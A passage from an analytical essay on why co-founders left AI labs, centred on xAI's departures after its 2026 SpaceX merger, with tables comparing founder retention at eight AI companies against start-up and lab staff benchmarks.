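| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | 12 March 2026 | Epochal |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Mid-March 2026 | Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss | DeepMind | Late March 2026 | Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | 27 March 2026 | – |

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) gives the dates of the first six departures, and The Decoder (2026) lists several of the earlier employers. Pohlen's date comes from AI Directory (2026), a secondary source that draws on TechCrunch. Nolan and The Decoder both wrote in February that half the founders had left, because they counted Musk as one of twelve founders, six of whom had left.

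Only Kosic is known to have returned to an incumbent. Five of the eleven have started their own companies. Babuschkin's River AI raised $1.1 billion in August 2026. Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched Epochal in November to build AI that forecasts events, and Zhang put in $100 million of his own money, according to *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026). These founders moved in the opposite direction to Verdict's cycle, leaving a company that was itself an incumbent by 2026 for new and much smaller ones.

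Four of the eleven co-founders left xAI in its first two and a half years. The other seven left within eight weeks of 2 February 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion and gave the founders shares in SpaceX, which went public in June.

Hardly any of them explained their departure in public. Yang cited his health. Ba reportedly resigned amid tension over demands for better models, though he thanked Musk and said he would stay close to the team. Musk wrote in February that a reorganisation had required parting ways with some people, so some of the exits may not have been voluntary. On 12 March, the day Zhang announced that he had left, Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).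 Kroiss and Nordeen were then the only co-founders left besides Musk, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The Next Web blamed Musk's management, which it thought suited rockets and cars better than research, where the best people have other options and little patience with instability. It reached this view largely by elimination, since xAI was not short of money or equipment. That is reasonable, and the companies Musk runs have lost many senior people before. But the merger could also explain the departures, and The Next Web doesn't separate the two explanations. By February, a founder who had joined a small laboratory in 2023 was working in a division of a rocket company, with shares that would soon be easy to sell.

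xAI has since relied on managers and engineers from elsewhere. Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at SpaceX, took charge of it, and in August SpaceX closed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, the maker of a coding tool. Musk told Cursor's staff that month that xAI had "fallen behind", according to Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, which relays The Information's report. It would be wrong to put this down to the lost founders alone. Musk was already complaining in March that xAI's coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and those tools were built while most of the founders were there.

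### Computing power, products and pay at xAI

xAI had most of what Kahn and Goldman thought neolabs lacked. Its training cluster was one of the world's largest, with more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it could offer its chatbot, Grok, to everyone who used X. A shortage of chips cannot be why its founders left, and Anthropic's founders had stayed together when they had far fewer.

The lack of products is harder to dismiss as an explanation. xAI had products, but its coding tools were weak and its chatbot "companions" were used less than Musk expected, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Perhaps researchers want to work on successful products. That explanation fits xAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines, but it is much less useful because it isn't specific to neolabs. People in any industry are more inclined to leave a company that is falling behind.

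Pay doesn't do much to explain the departures either. Suppose a co-founder owned half a per cent of xAI, worth $1.25 billion at the merger valuation. On the usual vesting schedule, two-thirds would have vested by March 2026, so leaving would have meant losing the rest, about $420 million, unless the merger released those shares early. A few established companies might have replaced that sum. But Zhang, Dai and Kroiss started a company, and Zhang invested in it. It seems more likely that they already had enough money to do what they liked, in which case wealth made leaving easier.

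Kahn and Goldman could still be right about neolabs, since one company can lose founders because it has no chips and another because of its owner. But the departures at xAI rule out the stronger claim that founders will stay if a company gets enough money, computing power and customers.

### Eight companies side by side

A fair comparison needs some companies chosen without regard to whether their founders left. Mistral, Reflection AI and Periodic Labs are three examples. Former staff of Google, Meta or OpenAI founded each of them in 2023 or later, and each had raised at least $300 million in a single round by the end of 2025. Other companies also meet these criteria.

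Arthur Mensch of DeepMind started Mistral in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both from DeepMind, founded Reflection AI, which builds open-weight models. Fedus founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who came from DeepMind. The table below counts Musk as a founder of xAI because it also counts Murati and Sutskever as founders of their companies. It leaves Mann out of Anthropic's founders.

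| Company | Began | Years to December 2026 | Founders at start | Left within 18 months | Founders remaining | Date of count | Known destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2021 | 5.9 | 7 | 0 | 7 | November 2026 | – |
| xAI | July 2023 | 3.4 | 12 | 1 | 1 | November 2026 | OpenAI (1), own companies (5) |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | 1.8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | December 2026 | OpenAI (3), Meta (1) |
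| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | July 2026 | Meta (1) |
| H Company | May 2024 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Late 2025 | Meta (1) |
| Mistral | April 2023 | 3.6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | September 2025 | – |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | 2.7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Late 2025 | – |
| Periodic Labs | March 2025 | 1.7 | 2 | Not known | 2 | Autumn 2025 | – |

The eight companies began with 40 founders, and 20 remained at the latest count. That share depends heavily on which companies are in the table. Without xAI, 9 of 28 founders had left, or about a third. Without Anthropic, 20 of 33 had left, or about three-fifths. None of the seven founders at the three companies selected by size had left.

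Those three counts are older than the others and may miss recent departures, although Antonoglou was still Reflection's chief technology officer in January 2026. Selecting companies by size also introduces bias, because a company that loses its founders early may never become large or may not stay large. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired two of the company's three founders and most of its staff. Inflection would have been on a list of the largest young AI companies at the end of 2023, but probably not on one made two years later.

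Comparisons of founder departures depend as much on the age of the labs as on which labs are chosen. In January 2025, eighteen months after its launch, xAI had lost one of its twelve founders and might have seemed stable, as Anthropic did. Fourteen months later, Musk was the only founder left. Mistral had lost no founders by the age of eighteen months, which is only slightly better than xAI's record at that age.

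One way to allow for the companies' different ages is to count founder-years, the total time founders spent at their companies up to the date they left or the date of the count. Three founders who each stay for two years contribute six founder-years. The eight companies total about 99 founder-years, 41 of them at Anthropic. They had 20 departures, or about 20 a year for every 100 founders. The rate is 35 without Anthropic and 13 without xAI.

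Of the 20 founders who left, seven are known to have joined an incumbent. Five of those seven returned to a former employer: Kosic, Tulloch, Zoph, Metz and Weng. Five other founders have started companies. The destinations of the remaining eight are unknown, so incumbents hired at least a third of those who left and possibly many more.

### Ordinary start-ups and laboratory staff

Founders leave ordinary start-ups too, though good figures are scarce. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *The 18 Mistakes That Kill Startups* (2006) that about 20 per cent of the companies it had funded had lost a founder. Y Combinator was then little more than a year old. If its companies had an average of 2.5 founders and an average age of nine months, and each affected company lost one founder, then 8 per cent of the founders had left, or roughly 11 per 100 founders a year.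 Those assumptions are guesses, and the sample was only a few dozen tiny companies, but it included every company Y Combinator had funded, including any that had failed.

Wasserman's *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) covers 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter still held the job when the company went public. These figures don't measure departures, because many founders who give up the top job, often because investors want a more experienced manager, stay at the company. At Thinking Machines, by contrast, the specialists have left and the chief executive remains.

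A count from share registers would be better than either, because a founder's shares stop vesting on the day they leave, whether or not a newspaper reports the departure. It would still miss founders whose shares had already fully vested, and it could not distinguish founders who resigned for a better job from those whose cofounders forced them out.

There is more information about staff at AI laboratories. For its *State of Talent Report* (2025), the venture firm SignalFire used public career profiles to calculate how many employees were still at a laboratory two years after joining. The yearly figures below assume that people leave at a steady rate.

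| Laboratory | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

These figures mostly predate Meta's recruitment drive in the summer of 2025, and people are often slow to update their profiles. Anthropic was also growing so fast that few of its employees had been there for two years when SignalFire collected its data. Even so, Anthropic also retained its staff better than OpenAI in Zeki's data.

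The eight companies' founders, at 20 departures a year for every 100, therefore left at about the same rate as OpenAI's or Meta's employees and, on a rough estimate, more often than Y Combinator's founders. That is surprising, given that the group includes several companies picked because their founders had left. Founders might be expected to leave less often than employees, since they own more of the company and chose what it would do. This is true at Anthropic, where all seven founders remain after 5.9 years. If each had had an 11 per cent chance of leaving every year, the chance of all seven staying that long would be about 1 per cent. At the 7 per cent a year that Zeki's data imply, it would be about 5 per cent.

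Such calculations assume that founders decide independently, but they don't. Metz resigned at the meeting where Murati announced Zoph's dismissal, and seven people left xAI within eight weeks of a merger. Departures that share a cause provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The table is best treated as eight observations, one for each company, and two of them largely determine the result.

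The three companies selected by size also provide only limited evidence. By the latest counts, their founders had worked there for a combined 12 years or so, and none had left. If founders left at the rate estimated for Y Combinator's early companies, the chance of seeing no departures in that much combined time would be about one in four. At 20 departures a year for every 100 founders, it would be about 7 per cent. The lack of departures is some evidence that these companies are more stable than Thinking Machines or xAI, but most of that evidence would disappear if one founder resigned from Mistral next month.
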